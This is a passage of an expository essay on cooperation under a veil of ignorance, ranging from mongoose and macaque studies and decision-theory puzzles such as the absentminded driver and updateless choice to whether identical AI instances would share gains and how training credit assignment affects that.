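When β is 0.5, cooperation rises quickly with relatedness at first and then levels off. Reducing relatedness from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers cooperation by 0.33, while increasing it from 0.5 to 0.8 raises cooperation by only 0.22. Knowledge of relatedness therefore reduces cooperation in distant groups more than it increases it in close ones, and overall cooperation is higher under ignorance (0.67) than with knowledge (0.61). When β is 2, cooperation rises slowly at first and then steeply, and it is lower under ignorance (0.33) than with knowledge (0.39). When β is 1, cooperation rises in a straight line, so the gains and losses cancel.

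Faria and Gardner found no reason to expect one kind of curve in nature more than the other, and knew of no experiment that had measured the effect on overall cooperation. Their model doesn't contradict the argument about equal prospects. An animal unsure how closely it is related to its group can still gain by taking a larger share of the output, so its ignorance doesn't tie its success to the group's.

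### Mongoose mothers that cannot identify their pups

Banded mongooses come closer to having equal prospects. They live in groups of about 10 to 30, and the pregnant females in a group usually give birth on the same morning in one underground den, with an average of five mothers to a litter. The mothers suckle the pups without apparent favouritism. But when births are out of step and a female has clues to which pups are not hers, she may kill them.

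After about a month the pups emerge, and each pairs up with an adult "escort" that feeds and protects it for roughly two more months. In *A veil of ignorance can promote fairness in a mammal society*, Marshall, Johnstone and colleagues (2021) asked who would look after the weaker pups. They began with a model of two unrelated mothers with one pup each. In the model, more care improves a pup's chances, but each additional bit helps the pup less and burdens the mother more than the last. Providing care also burdens a mother in poor condition more than one in good condition.

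If the mothers knew which pup was which, each would raise her own. Behind the veil, each pup has an even chance of being hers, so she has reason to care for both. The table shows the paper's two illustrative cases under this condition, with each mother giving the amount of care that serves her best. Each payoff is the average survival value of the two pups minus the mother's own loss from giving care.

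| Differences between mothers and between pups | Who raises the smaller pup | Final investment in smaller and larger pup | Weaker mother's payoff | Stronger mother's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Weaker mother | 0.29 and 0.44 | 0.270 | 0.269 |
| Small | Stronger mother | 0.36 and 0.38 | 0.281 | 0.267 |
| Large | Weaker mother | 0.23 and 0.53 | 0.272 | 0.270 |
| Large | Stronger mother | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.305 | 0.275 |

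When the differences are large, both mothers do better if the stronger one raises the smaller pup, and the pups end up equal. When the differences are small, the mothers are in what Marshall and colleagues call the "zone of disagreement", where each would rather have the larger pup because it needs less care. If the stronger mother gets the larger pup, the pups end up more unequal than they began.

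The veil fails in this zone because it hides only part of what matters to a mother. She doesn't know whose pup she is raising, but she knows that she will bear the burden of raising it. The two payoffs in the second row add up to more than those in the first, so the second row would be better for the pair, but the stronger mother would be slightly worse off.

To test the model, the researchers made the differences larger. In seven wild groups in Uganda, over 34 breeding attempts, they fed half the pregnant females an average of 50 grams of cooked egg a day and left the rest as they were, giving 101 fed and 97 unfed mothers. Fed mothers gained more weight and had heavier pups, at an estimated 165 grams at birth against 142. (The researchers had to estimate this, since the pups were underground.)

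Fed mothers then did more escorting than unfed ones, and they directed the extra care to the unfed mothers' pups instead of their own. Unfed mothers and males showed no clear preference. The smaller pups got more food from their escorts and caught up. They averaged 299 grams at 30 days, compared with 316 for the others, and 421 grams between 60 and 90 days, compared with 414. The researchers found no difference in survival at three months, six months or a year.

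Marshall and colleagues reject the idea that the fed mothers were helping their relatives, although females in a group are often related and a smaller niece might benefit more from care than a larger daughter. In their model, mothers who knew their own pups would swap them only if relatedness between the mothers was about 0.7 or more, even when one pup was three times the size of the other. The actual median relatedness was 0.24, and the largest pup in a litter was typically about one and a half times the size of the smallest. Median relatedness between female escorts and the pups they looked after was lower still, at 0.11.

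The experiment varied inequality but not ignorance. It had no comparison group of mothers who could identify their pups, so the case for the veil rests on the model and on the killings that occur when births are not synchronized. These mongooses also do not usually even out differences between pups. In ordinary litters, larger pups get more escorting, as the model predicts when mothers are in similar condition. In *Ignorance breeds fairness*, an account for general readers, the researchers conclude that selfish animals can evolve fairness as long as they act behind a veil, but their model also requires the animals to be unequal enough to agree on who should do the extra work.

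### Macaques and a spinning tray

*Choices behind the veil of ignorance in Formosan macaques* (2022) hid a monkey's payoff by spinning its food. A monkey chose between two trays of grapes, one with 2 portions at each end and the other with 3 at one end and 1 at the other. The experimenters then spun the chosen tray either one full turn or one and a half, so the monkey had an even chance of getting either end. A second monkey got the other end. Four monkeys made the choices, in 19 pairings of 32 trials each.

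Both trays held 4 portions, so a chooser interested only in the total or in its own expected payoff would have no preference. A chooser following the maximin rule would always take the even tray. The monkeys took it 34% of the time, compared with 23% when they faced the same gamble without a partner, as the Mannheim students had. In all 19 pairings, the chooser took the even tray more often with a partner present.

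The researchers call this a degree of impartiality, but they trace it to a dislike of getting less than a partner. In another test, with no spinning, the choosing monkey always got 1 portion and decided whether its partner got 1 or 3. Monkeys that were more inclined to give the partner only 1 were also more inclined to choose the even tray behind the veil. A monkey with this dislike has good reason to avoid a gamble that might leave it with the smaller share, whether or not it cares about fairness.

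Heavier monkeys minded falling behind more, which may explain the link. But only four monkeys made choices, so any difference between individuals could produce such a pattern. The monkeys also did the trials without a partner first, so the researchers could not rule out that some of the change came from practice.

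## Choosing without knowing which copy you are, 1997 to 2024

The macaques chose their trays before a spin decided who got which end, but when two copies of a sleeping person wake in identical rooms, there may be no random draw still to come.

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, contrasts the copies' uncertainty with that of someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is. Biological processes determine the one time at which the sleeper wakes that morning, and someone watching the bed could also be unsure when that is. With the copies, an observer who knows all the physical facts has nothing left to wonder about, but the copies themselves still have a question, which they can ask only by using the word "I". Adlam calls this pure self-locating uncertainty.

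### The absentminded driver

Forgetfulness can put a single person in a similar position. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, described a driver in a bar planning the trip home. The first highway exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0 to the driver. The second leads home, worth 4. A driver who passes both ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at the second the driver won't remember passing the first.

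The driver can't follow the plan "continue, then exit", because it requires telling the exits apart. Always exiting yields 0 and always continuing yields 1, but it is possible to do better by leaving it to chance. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the chance of reaching the motel is p² and the chance of getting home is p(1 − p). The plan is worth

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²,

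which is highest when p is 2/3. It then yields 4/3.

Now the driver reaches an exit. Every trip passes the first exit and two-thirds of trips reach the second, so it seems reasonable to put the chance that this is the first at 3/5. But if it is the second, the driver should certainly turn off. Suppose the driver can choose a new p for this exit and any that follow. The new plan is worth

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

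which is highest when p is only 1/3. The driver now wants to abandon the plan, although they knew all along that they would reach an exit, and they still want to get home. A driver who gave in to this reasoning on every trip would average 1, less than the 4/3 they had planned for.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no inconsistency. They argued that a driver at one exit decides only what to do there, and must expect the same reasoning to apply at the other. So take it as given that the driver continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Turning off now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5. The driver has no reason to prefer either act, and so no reason to depart from the plan. (Both values exceed 4/3 because they are averages over exits, and the trips that avoid the dangerous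 area pass two exits.)

This test always accepts the best plan, but it sometimes accepts worse ones too. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein also asked why a driver should assume that changing their mind now has no bearing on what they do later in identical circumstances. They found both ways of reasoning plausible and did not choose between them.

The puzzle has remained open. Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, argue that reaching an exit gives the driver information, because it rules out having already turned off at the first. In one of their models, the best probability of continuing is then about 0.53. Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, had participants plan their chances of exiting on 56 maps, then choose again at individual exits. There were too many maps for participants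 to remember which they had already seen. At the exits, they chose to exit more often than they had planned.

Being unable to tell the exits apart also lowers the best achievable payoff. The economist Itzhak Gilboa recast the problem as a game between two agents who want the same thing and meet the exits in random order. If one always exits and the other always continues, they average 2, because half the time the one who continues goes first. Agents with nothing to tell them apart can't take different roles like this, so their best available policy may be worse than the best one for the group.

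### Dr Evil and his duplicate

The driver wants the same thing at both exits. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga considered someone who cares only about himself. Dr Evil, safe in a battlestation on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has created an exact duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of the station. It can't do anything to the real Dr Evil, but it will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes.

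Elga argues that Dr Evil should now think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original. Suppose destroying the Earth is worth 10 to him, torture −100 and surrender 0. Refusing to surrender then has an expected payoff of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−100) = −45, so he should surrender.

He can reach this conclusion without caring about the other man or expecting him to choose the same way, because each man's choice affects only his own payoff. Their payoffs total −90 if both refuse and 0 if both surrender. Equal chances are therefore enough to make the selfish choice best for the pair. In the divided-gain example, by contrast, equal chances could not give a party that controlled only its own conduct a reason to share.

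Elga supports the even chances with an argument about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whichever way it lands. Al and the duplicate then wake, each unsure who he is and how the coin fell. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe:

- The chance of heads is 10%.
- It would still be 10% if he learned that he was Al, because the duplication happens either way.
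- It would still be 10% if he learned "either the coin landed heads and I am Al, or it landed tails and I am the duplicate".

The second claim makes "tails, and I am Al" nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al". The third makes "tails, and I am the duplicate" also nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al". So the two tails possibilities are equally likely, at 45% each, and the two heads possibilities are 5% each.

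To defend the third claim, Elga imagines that the researchers wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes can infer the statement in the third claim but, Elga thinks, learns nothing about the coin. Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, argues that this reasoning repeats a well-known mistake in the Monty Hall problem. After a contestant on a game show picks a door, the host opens a losing one, and many contestants wrongly conclude that switching to the remaining door wouldn't help.

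A calculation shows why the third claim is doubtful. Suppose Al starts out 90% sure that he is Al. Before he learns the statement, "heads, and I am Al" has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and "tails, and I am the duplicate" has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Learning that one of them is true should raise his estimate of heads from 10% to 50%. The estimate stays at 10% only if he already thought he was equally likely to be either man, so it is hard to accept the third claim without first accepting Elga's conclusion.

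Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects more broadly that principles like Elga's usually confuse uncertainty with risk. Not knowing which of two people you are does not give you 50–50 odds, just as knowing nothing about a horse race does not give you odds on the winner.

### How good news can spoil a good plan

A puzzle from the online forum LessWrong shows that learning one's position can undo a plan even when everybody wants the same thing. *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* describes the puzzle, which is named after the forum member who devised it. Ten people who all care about the same charity go into separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, one of them, picked at random, becomes a "decider", and if it lands tails, nine of them do. Each person learns whether they are a decider, but not how many deciders there are.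 The deciders then say "yea" or "nay", and the charity gets nothing if they disagree.

| What all the deciders say | Donation if heads | Donation if tails | Expected donation beforehand | Expected donation for someone who learns they are a decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yea | $100 | $1,000 | $550 | $910 |
| Nay | $700 | $700 | $700 | $700 |

Before the toss, all ten would agree to say "nay". Then one of them learns that they are a decider. This is nine times as likely after tails as after heads, so they correctly conclude that the chance of tails is 90%. "Yea" now seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910. Every decider can reason this way, however the coin landed. If they all say "yea", the charity gets $550 on average instead of $700.

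The $910 is an average over deciders. Suppose everyone says "yea" in 100 rounds, and the coin lands tails in 50 of them. Those 50 rounds have 450 deciders, who each see a donation of $1,000. The 50 heads rounds have 50 deciders, who each see $100. The average over the 500 deciders is $910, but the average over the 100 rounds is $550. The first average is higher because it counts each $1,000 donation nine times, though the charity receives it only once.

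Several forum members therefore suggested dividing the credit. If nine deciders share responsibility for a donation, "yea" is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 to each, and "nay" is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. This restores the right answer, but it needs a justification, because a decider who wants the charity to have as much money as possible doesn't ordinarily value a donation less when others helped make it happen.

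### Updateless choice

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed that an agent should not let such news change how it weighs the possibilities. Dai imagined an AI that knows its own program and considers what would happen if that program gave each possible answer to a particular input. The same program might be running in several places, or someone might be predicting what it would do, so a single answer could affect what happens in more than one place. The AI picks the answer with the best consequences, judged by the odds it started with. This approach became known as updateless decision theory.

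Dai's first example was a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced earlier that year. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads. Refusing saves you $100, but before the toss the policy of paying was worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the two standard theories of rational choice (illustrated by the twins below) both imply that you should refuse now, though agreeing in advance to pay would have been worthwhile under both.

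*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a later version of the theory. The agent first works out the expected value of every possible list that gives a response for each situation it might face. It chooses the list with the highest expected value, then looks up its response when a situation arises. In the case of the ten people and the charity, the best list includes "if you are a decider, say nay". An agent that learns it is a decider follows that entry and keeps the same list.

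People behind Rawls's veil had to consider whether they could keep their agreement once they knew their positions. An updateless agent needs no contract or penalty to hold it to a plan, because it never re-evaluates the plan from the position it ends up in. This may not be rational, since if you have seen the coin land heads, paying simply costs you $100. The case for paying is stronger as advice to someone designing an agent or deciding what sort of agent to become. Dai also relied on an unspecified "mathematical intuition" to estimate what would follow if the program gave a different answer, and described this as an open problem.

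Selfish agents raise a further difficulty. One forum member replaced the predictor with a second person. A coin picks one of two people who care nothing for each other and asks that person to give up $100. If they agree, the other gets $10,000. Before the toss, each person expects to gain $4,950 if both would pay. An updateless person can still decide based on that earlier expectation, provided they expect the other to reason alike. But two copies created with their roles already fixed have no earlier moment of this kind, so the theory must specify whose payoff to count.

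In the comments on *SUDT*, a LessWrong post about a simplified updateless theory, one reader suggested that such a theory might also need a "veil of ignorance" over the decider's identity. One reply was that an agent's values are part of the problem, not something decision theory should supply. If so, updateless choice protects the plan that is best for the group when agents share a goal, but it doesn't by itself give selfish copies a shared goal.

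### What a copy cares about

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) made the copies' goals central. The paper starts from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. After heads, they wake her on Monday only. After tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what should she think the chance of heads is? "Halfers" say 1/2, because she always knew she would wake. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only one of the three awakenings follows heads and she can't tell them apart. Counting frequencies doesn't settle the dispute, because over many repetitions about half the tosses would be heads but only about a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

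Armstrong argues that Beauty can decide what to do without answering the question if she knows what she cares about. She may be devoted to a cause, or to the total or average well-being of everyone. Or she may be selfish and not care even about herself on another day. Two selfish copies resemble two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". Armstrong notes that the Monday Beauty would not obviously give up a chocolate so that the Tuesday Beauty could have three.

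A bet shows how much the goal matters. Suppose a coin toss decides whether one copy or two wake in separate, identical rooms. Each copy can buy a ticket at price x that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. Because the copies are identical, all of them buy or none do.

| What each copy cares about | Value of the policy "buy" | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's total gain | ½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) | 2/3 |
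| Everyone's average gain | ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) | 1/2 |
| Its own gain, if it would have existed either way | ½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) | 1/2 |

The first kind of copy bets like a thirder and the other two bet like halfers, although none of them uses a probability of being in a particular room. But the selfish copy should pay up to 2/3 if it thinks it is equally likely to be the person who exists either way or the one who exists only after tails. Armstrong also finds that "selfish" has two meanings here, which lead to different decisions.

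These disagreements arise because the number of copies varies. When the number is fixed and each position is equally likely, all three kinds rank policies the same way.

This assumes that the copies act as one. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory justifies that assumption through "self-confirming linkings". If every copy believes that the others will decide as it does, and acts on that belief, the belief is true. Armstrong claims only that agents gain by following the theory, not that it is the ideal theory of choice.

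### Twins who know who they are

People who know who they are can also face the question of whether to rely on another's similar reasoning. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe a twin prisoner's dilemma in which identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who reason very similarly, have robbed a bank. Each can cooperate, by not testifying against the other, or defect. In the simplest version, the twins get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 5 and the other gets 0.

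In causal reasoning, Dorothea judges an act only by what it brings about, holding Theodora's choice fixed. By this standard she should defect, because defecting gets her 5 instead of 3 if Theodora cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if Theodora defects. In evidential reasoning, she judges an act by what she should expect given that she does it. Theodora will probably choose as she does, so Dorothea can expect nearly 3 if she cooperates and little more than 2 if she defects. By this standard she should cooperate, provided the twins are similar enough. If Theodora's choice matches hers with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 2q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is better only when q is above 5/6.

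Dorothea's case is the reverse of Dr Evil's. She knows who she is, and only the link between the twins' choices gives her a selfish reason to cooperate. Binmore, who dismissed a similar argument as magical, would say that the link gives her no reason to cooperate, since her choice doesn't affect Theodora's.

Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal reasoner could reach the same result by being less sure who she is. Suppose Theodora decides by running an exact simulation of Dorothea and copying its choice. Dorothea can't tell whether she is the real Dorothea or the simulation, and thinks the two equally likely. If she is real, cooperating costs her 2, whatever Theodora does. If she is the simulation, cooperating makes Theodora cooperate, which is worth 3 to the real Dorothea. On average, cooperating gains ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = ½, so causal reasoning now recommends it. (The simulation has to care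 about the real Dorothea's payoff. A simulation that cared only about itself would have no reason to do her this favour.)

The method also works when the twins' choices are less closely linked. In one of the paper's examples, Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of the first time, and is more indecisive than her sister. Dorothea can treat each choice as if Theodora ran three simulations of her and followed the majority with probability 5/6. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so she gives herself a 1/7 chance of being real.

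Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and given suitable beliefs of this kind, the policy that looked best beforehand is always permissible under causal reasoning. Other policies may be permissible too, as in the example of the ten people and the charity. If a decider who puts the probability of tails at 90% treats the others' answers as fixed and expects them to say "nay", saying "nay" is worth $700 and saying "yea" is worth only $10, because after tails the disagreement leaves the charity with nothing. If the decider expects the others to say "yea", then "yea" is worth $910 and "nay" is worth $70. Either plan is therefore permissible under causal reasoning once everyone expects it. Evidential reasoning does worse here, because a decider who has updated on the news and expects all the others to match compares $910 with $700 and says "yea". Linked choices therefore don't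 guarantee the group-optimal policy if the parties also update on their positions.

The method requires that a small change in how likely Dorothea is to cooperate never causes a sudden jump in what Theodora does. Such a jump occurs if, for example, Theodora cooperates only when Dorothea is certain to. Cooper and colleagues show that for some links with such jumps, no reasonable beliefs about who one is will always make causal reasoning compatible with the best plan.

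### Whether "I can't tell" means "equal chances"

Harsanyi could stipulate that the impartial observer had equal chances, since the observer was imaginary. A copy in one of two rooms needs a reason to think its chances are equal, and Adlam argues that there isn't a compelling one. Someone who sleeps without an alarm can base the probability of each waking time on the process that determines when people wake. There are physical facts about Dr Evil and about his duplicate, but no comparable process determined which of them is "me".

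Adlam adds that betting can't show which probabilities are right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined prisoners in 100 cells, 90 of them blue on the outside, and argued that each prisoner should be 90% sure of being in a blue cell, because if they all bet on blue, 90% of them will win. This is a good reason to bet on blue if the aim is for as many prisoners as possible to win. But on Adlam's view, that aim is then what justifies the bet, and the 90% only expresses the aim.

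If Adlam is right, the impartiality that selfishness was supposed to produce may come from the even chances instead. In the earlier example, one party can take 10 and leave the other with nothing, or share so that each gets 6. Suppose two identical copies are already in these roles but can't tell who is the divider, and each is 70% confident that it is. Each then expects 7 from a rule of taking and 6 from a rule of sharing, so both prefer taking, even though it leaves the pair with 10 in total instead of 12. Adlam's argument implies that neither has made a mistake about the probabilities.

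Copies that share a goal can largely avoid this problem. A copy that wants the largest total can compare 12 with 10 without asking which copy it is. For selfish copies, one reply is to bring back a real lottery. Suppose that after the duplication, while both copies are still asleep, someone tosses a fair coin to decide which becomes the divider, so each has a 50% chance. If a copy assigns probability c to being the original, its chance of being the divider is c × ½ + (1 − c) × ½, which is ½ whatever c is.

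This still assumes that the result of the toss is not evidence about whether one was the original. Adlam's position may allow a copy to deny this, but the copy would then have to believe that the result is somehow correlated with who "I" am, which is much stranger than having no view about the odds. The reply works only if somebody can assign the roles after the copying. The Philosophy Defense Force couldn't use it, because it cannot get Dr Evil off the moon.

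## Whether identical AI instances would choose for the group for the same reason

Identical AI instances may well choose what is best for all of them, but usually not for the reason that applies to genes. Fair meiosis aligns a gene's interest with the organism's by fixing the gene's share of the gametes. Two AI instances might instead agree because neither knows its role, because they think alike, or because they want the same thing. Some of these reasons are much weaker than others.

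The example of the divided gain shows the differences. Suppose the two parties are instances of one model, and each wants as much as possible for itself. The divider can again take 10 and leave the other with nothing, or share so that each gets 6.

### Five versions of one choice

| Version | Sharing is worth | Taking is worth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh coin toss reassigns the portions after the division | 6 | 5 | Share |
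| Before the draw, each instance settles what it will do if it becomes the divider | 6 or 3 | 8 or 5 | Take |
| The same, but the other's choice matches with probability m and the reasoning is evidential | 3 + 3m | 8 − 3m | Share if m is above 5/6 |
| The instance knows that it is the divider | 6 | 10 | Take |
| Both instances value the total | 12 | 10 | Share |

In the first version, one instance divides the gain, and then a fair coin toss decides who gets which portion. Dividing the gain into 10 and 0 gives the divider an even chance of each, worth 5 on average, while an equal division gives it 6 for certain. So a selfish divider shares, even though it knows its role and assumes nothing about how the other instance thinks. Genes under fair meiosis are in the same position. A variant can affect how many gametes the organism leaves, but a fresh draw decides which gametes carry it.

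Now suppose that the divider keeps whatever it takes, but each instance must decide whether to share or take before a fair coin picks the divider. The veil of ignorance is perfect, since neither instance knows its role and each is equally likely to be the divider, but they still face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the other instance would share, an instance expects 6 from sharing and ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8 from taking. If the other would take, it expects 3 from sharing and 5 from taking. Taking is better by 2 either way, so a causal reasoner takes. When both take, each expects 5, although each would have received 6 if both had shared.

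An evidential reasoner also treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. If the two choices match with probability m, sharing is worth 6m + 3(1 − m), or 3 + 3m, and taking is worth 5m + 8(1 − m), or 8 − 3m. With a 90% chance of matching, sharing is worth 5.7 and taking 5.3, so the evidential reasoner shares. With an 80% chance, sharing is worth 5.4 and taking 5.6, so it takes. A causal reasoner chooses to take in both cases.

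Once an instance learns that it is the divider, the fact that the other instance would choose the same way no longer gives it a reason to share, because the other instance has nothing to divide. It takes, since taking gives it 10 and sharing gives it 6. An updateless instance, which follows the policy that looked best before it learned its role, might still share, but only if it also expects the other instance to follow the same policy. If it considers only its own conduct, the policy that looked best beforehand was to take.

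In the last version, both instances want the largest total, so the divider shares whether or not the veil hides its role.

### What an instance must not be able to infer

The first and second versions both give each instance an even chance of either portion, but only the first leads a causal reasoner to share. In the second, as in the original coin example, an instance's choice takes effect only if that instance becomes the divider, so it can reason as if it already had the role.

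Equal chances give a selfish causal reasoner a reason to choose for the group only if being the one who decides carries no information about one's share. Reassigning the portions afterwards meets this condition. So does a single rule that binds whoever becomes the divider, which is what Harsanyi's observer chooses. The sperm-killing SD chromosome in fruit flies violates it, because the chromosome that does the killing is also the one in the surviving sperm. The mongoose mothers meet only half of the condition, because each knows that she will bear the burden of the care she gives.

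Matching is an attempt to get the effect of a single rule when no one has the power to impose one. If two instances are certain to choose alike, an evidential reasoner can treat its own choice as deciding what happens, whichever of them becomes the divider.

However, high agreement between instances isn't enough for this. An instance that is willing to share loses 2 on average, since half the time it gives up 4. It gains 3 on average if the other is willing to share, since half the time it then gets 6 instead of nothing. By evidential reasoning, sharing is therefore in an instance's interest only if it makes the other more likely to share by more than about 67 percentage points. Suppose instances share 95% of the time, each independently of the other. Any two will agree in about 90% of cases, which is above 5/6. But an instance that took would still face a partner with a 95% chance of sharing,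 so the agreement gives it no selfish reason to share. Anyone who measured only how often instances agree could easily miss this.

### Where real instances stand

*How to Count AIs* opens with a story set in 2030. A user accepts an offer to speed up a home internet connection, and the assistant starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network's performance, others consult another company's system, and each could have its own task and memory. Instances like these would usually know their roles from the start. An instance can also find clues to its position in its tools, its file names or the log of other instances' actions.

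A developer could try to remove all these clues, but that would only move selfish instances from the version where they know their roles to the one where they decide before the draw, and a causal reasoner takes in both versions. Reassigning the portions after the choice is more reliable because nothing has to be kept secret beforehand. For example, one instance could divide a budget of computing time between two jobs, and a scheduler could then toss a coin to decide which instance does which job. The coin could be biased up to 60%, the same limit as in the original example.

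This works only if each instance wants its own job to go well, whichever job that turns out to be. An instance bargaining for a particular buyer can trade places with the seller's instance halfway through only if both are willing to change clients.

In practice, copies also match less closely than the word "copy" suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the general problem as what to do when the world contains several approximate copies of oneself. It mentions the idea of treating exact copies as completely under one's "logical control", but it is much less clear how far this should apply to a copy that has read different documents.

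Agents can differ and still decide alike if their differences don't affect the decision. Armstrong considers two agents who may buy a coupon, each with an independent 50% chance of valuing it at five pence more than its face value. They can count on deciding alike unless the price falls within a certain five-pence range, where a difference in their tastes might matter. Similarly, two AI instances could have had very different conversations and still make the same choice about whether to share, provided nothing in those conversations bears on that choice. A system prompt instructing one of them to bargain hard would probably bear on it.

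Even instances with identical contexts can give different answers, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Such instances do have the same probability of sharing. If both share with probability p, and their random choices are independent, each has an expected payoff of 5 + p. This is highest when p is 1, so always sharing is the best common policy. But for any given p, taking is still worth 2 more than sharing, and this tension matters in training.

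Updateless choice may be a poor fit for the instances that most need it. An instance that identifies with its own running process may have started with its role already in the prompt, like copies created with their roles fixed. An instance that identifies with its weights existed before the roles were assigned, but it has no conflict with the other instance to settle. A defender of updateless choice can reply that the theory requires only starting odds, not a time when the instance was actually ignorant of its role. The process would then need odds on which of the two processes it would be, and Adlam's doubts about such odds apply.

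Most AI instances probably aren't in the same position as genes. When one user sets many of them to work on a single problem, they share a goal, so they don't need a veil of ignorance to choose for the group. Instances working for rival clients have no veil, because each knows which client it works for.

### What training on shared weights rewards

Two instances of one model are more like two copies of the same gene variant than like rival variants. Natural selection doesn't favour one copy of a variant over an identical copy, and training likewise changes a single set of weights, which both instances run. If one instance gets 10 and the other gets nothing, the first instance's weights haven't outperformed the second's, because they are the same weights. One might therefore expect training to favour sharing, which yields 12 in total rather than 10.

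Whether it does depends on how the developers assign credit. In reinforcement learning, a program tries various actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. Suppose the developers run many pairs of instances, score each version of the weights by the average payoff of its instances, and keep the version with the highest score. The average is 5 + p, so this favours weights that always share.

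Suppose instead that training credits each choice with the reward of the instance that made it. A divider gets credit for 10 if it takes and 6 if it shares. When it takes, the other instance gets zero, but that zero isn't counted against taking because the other instance made no choice. Training then favours taking, and the average payoff falls to 5. The same thing happened with Skyrms's animals when they met at random.

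Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied this problem mathematically. They begin with the example of self-driving cars. If a car drives cautiously on randomly chosen days, it will probably have fewer accidents on those days, because other drivers can't tell which days they are. But if a whole fleet is always cautious, other drivers learn to cut in front of its cars. Comparing single days therefore gives misleading evidence about a policy of constant caution.

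The paper's title refers to Newcomb's problem, in which a player may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if it expected the player to leave the transparent one. In the simplified version Bell and colleagues use, the opaque box holds 10 if the player is expected to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A policy of taking one box therefore earns 10 and a policy of taking both earns 5, even though taking the second box adds 5 whatever the predictor expects.

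Bell and colleagues considered learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose whichever looks best. They proved that, if its estimates become accurate, such a learner can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy. This means that every action the policy takes must be among the best available to someone already following it. Taking one box isn't ratifiable, because a player who always does so would earn more by taking both just once. The learner therefore can't settle on the policy that earns 10. (In other problems it may never settle on anything.)

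Bell and colleagues note that, in a symmetric game against an opponent that follows the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when two players following it are in a Nash equilibrium. In the divided gain, the only ratifiable policy is to take, so a learner of this kind cannot settle on sharing when it plays against another instance of itself, even though the two instances always have identical weights.

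A common goal doesn't remove the problem entirely. In another of the paper's examples, two players each get 2 if both choose option a, 1 if both choose option b, and nothing if they choose differently. Always choosing b is ratifiable, because a player who switched to a alone would get nothing. Two instances with no conflict between them can therefore both keep choosing the worse option.

Other researchers have studied learners that assign values to whole policies. According to Bell and colleagues, this work usually finds that such learners come to follow the policy that evidential reasoning ranks highest. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) revisits Newcomb's problem and argues that neither causal nor evidential reasoning captures its causal structure accurately.

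These theorems cover simple learners. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Bell and colleagues leave those to later work, but the divided gain suggests a similar split among these methods. An instance loses 2 by becoming more willing to share and gains 3 when its partner makes the same change. A method that credits an instance's choices only with that instance's reward counts the loss but not the gain. One that credits the choices of both instances with the rewards of both counts a net gain of 1.

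Sometimes the reward comes from an overseer who judges how good a choice was likely to be. Oesterheld (2019) points out that the agent's choice then depends on both the decision theory it uses to seek a high score and the one the overseer uses to calculate that score. An overseer who holds the other instance's choice fixed will lower the score for sharing by 2, however the instance reasons. Because the instances share weights, training changes both together, but the developers still have to decide whose payoff counts.

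### Doubt created on purpose

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, ask whether AI systems should be designed to be uncertain about their position. They propose studying "self-indication uncertainty", a system's awareness that it may be running in a test, in ordinary use or on a hacker's computer. They suggest that a program that knows it is running on many machines might consider what would happen if all its copies made the same decision. They compare this to a voter who thinks of staying at home and then wonders whether the party's other supporters are thinking the same.

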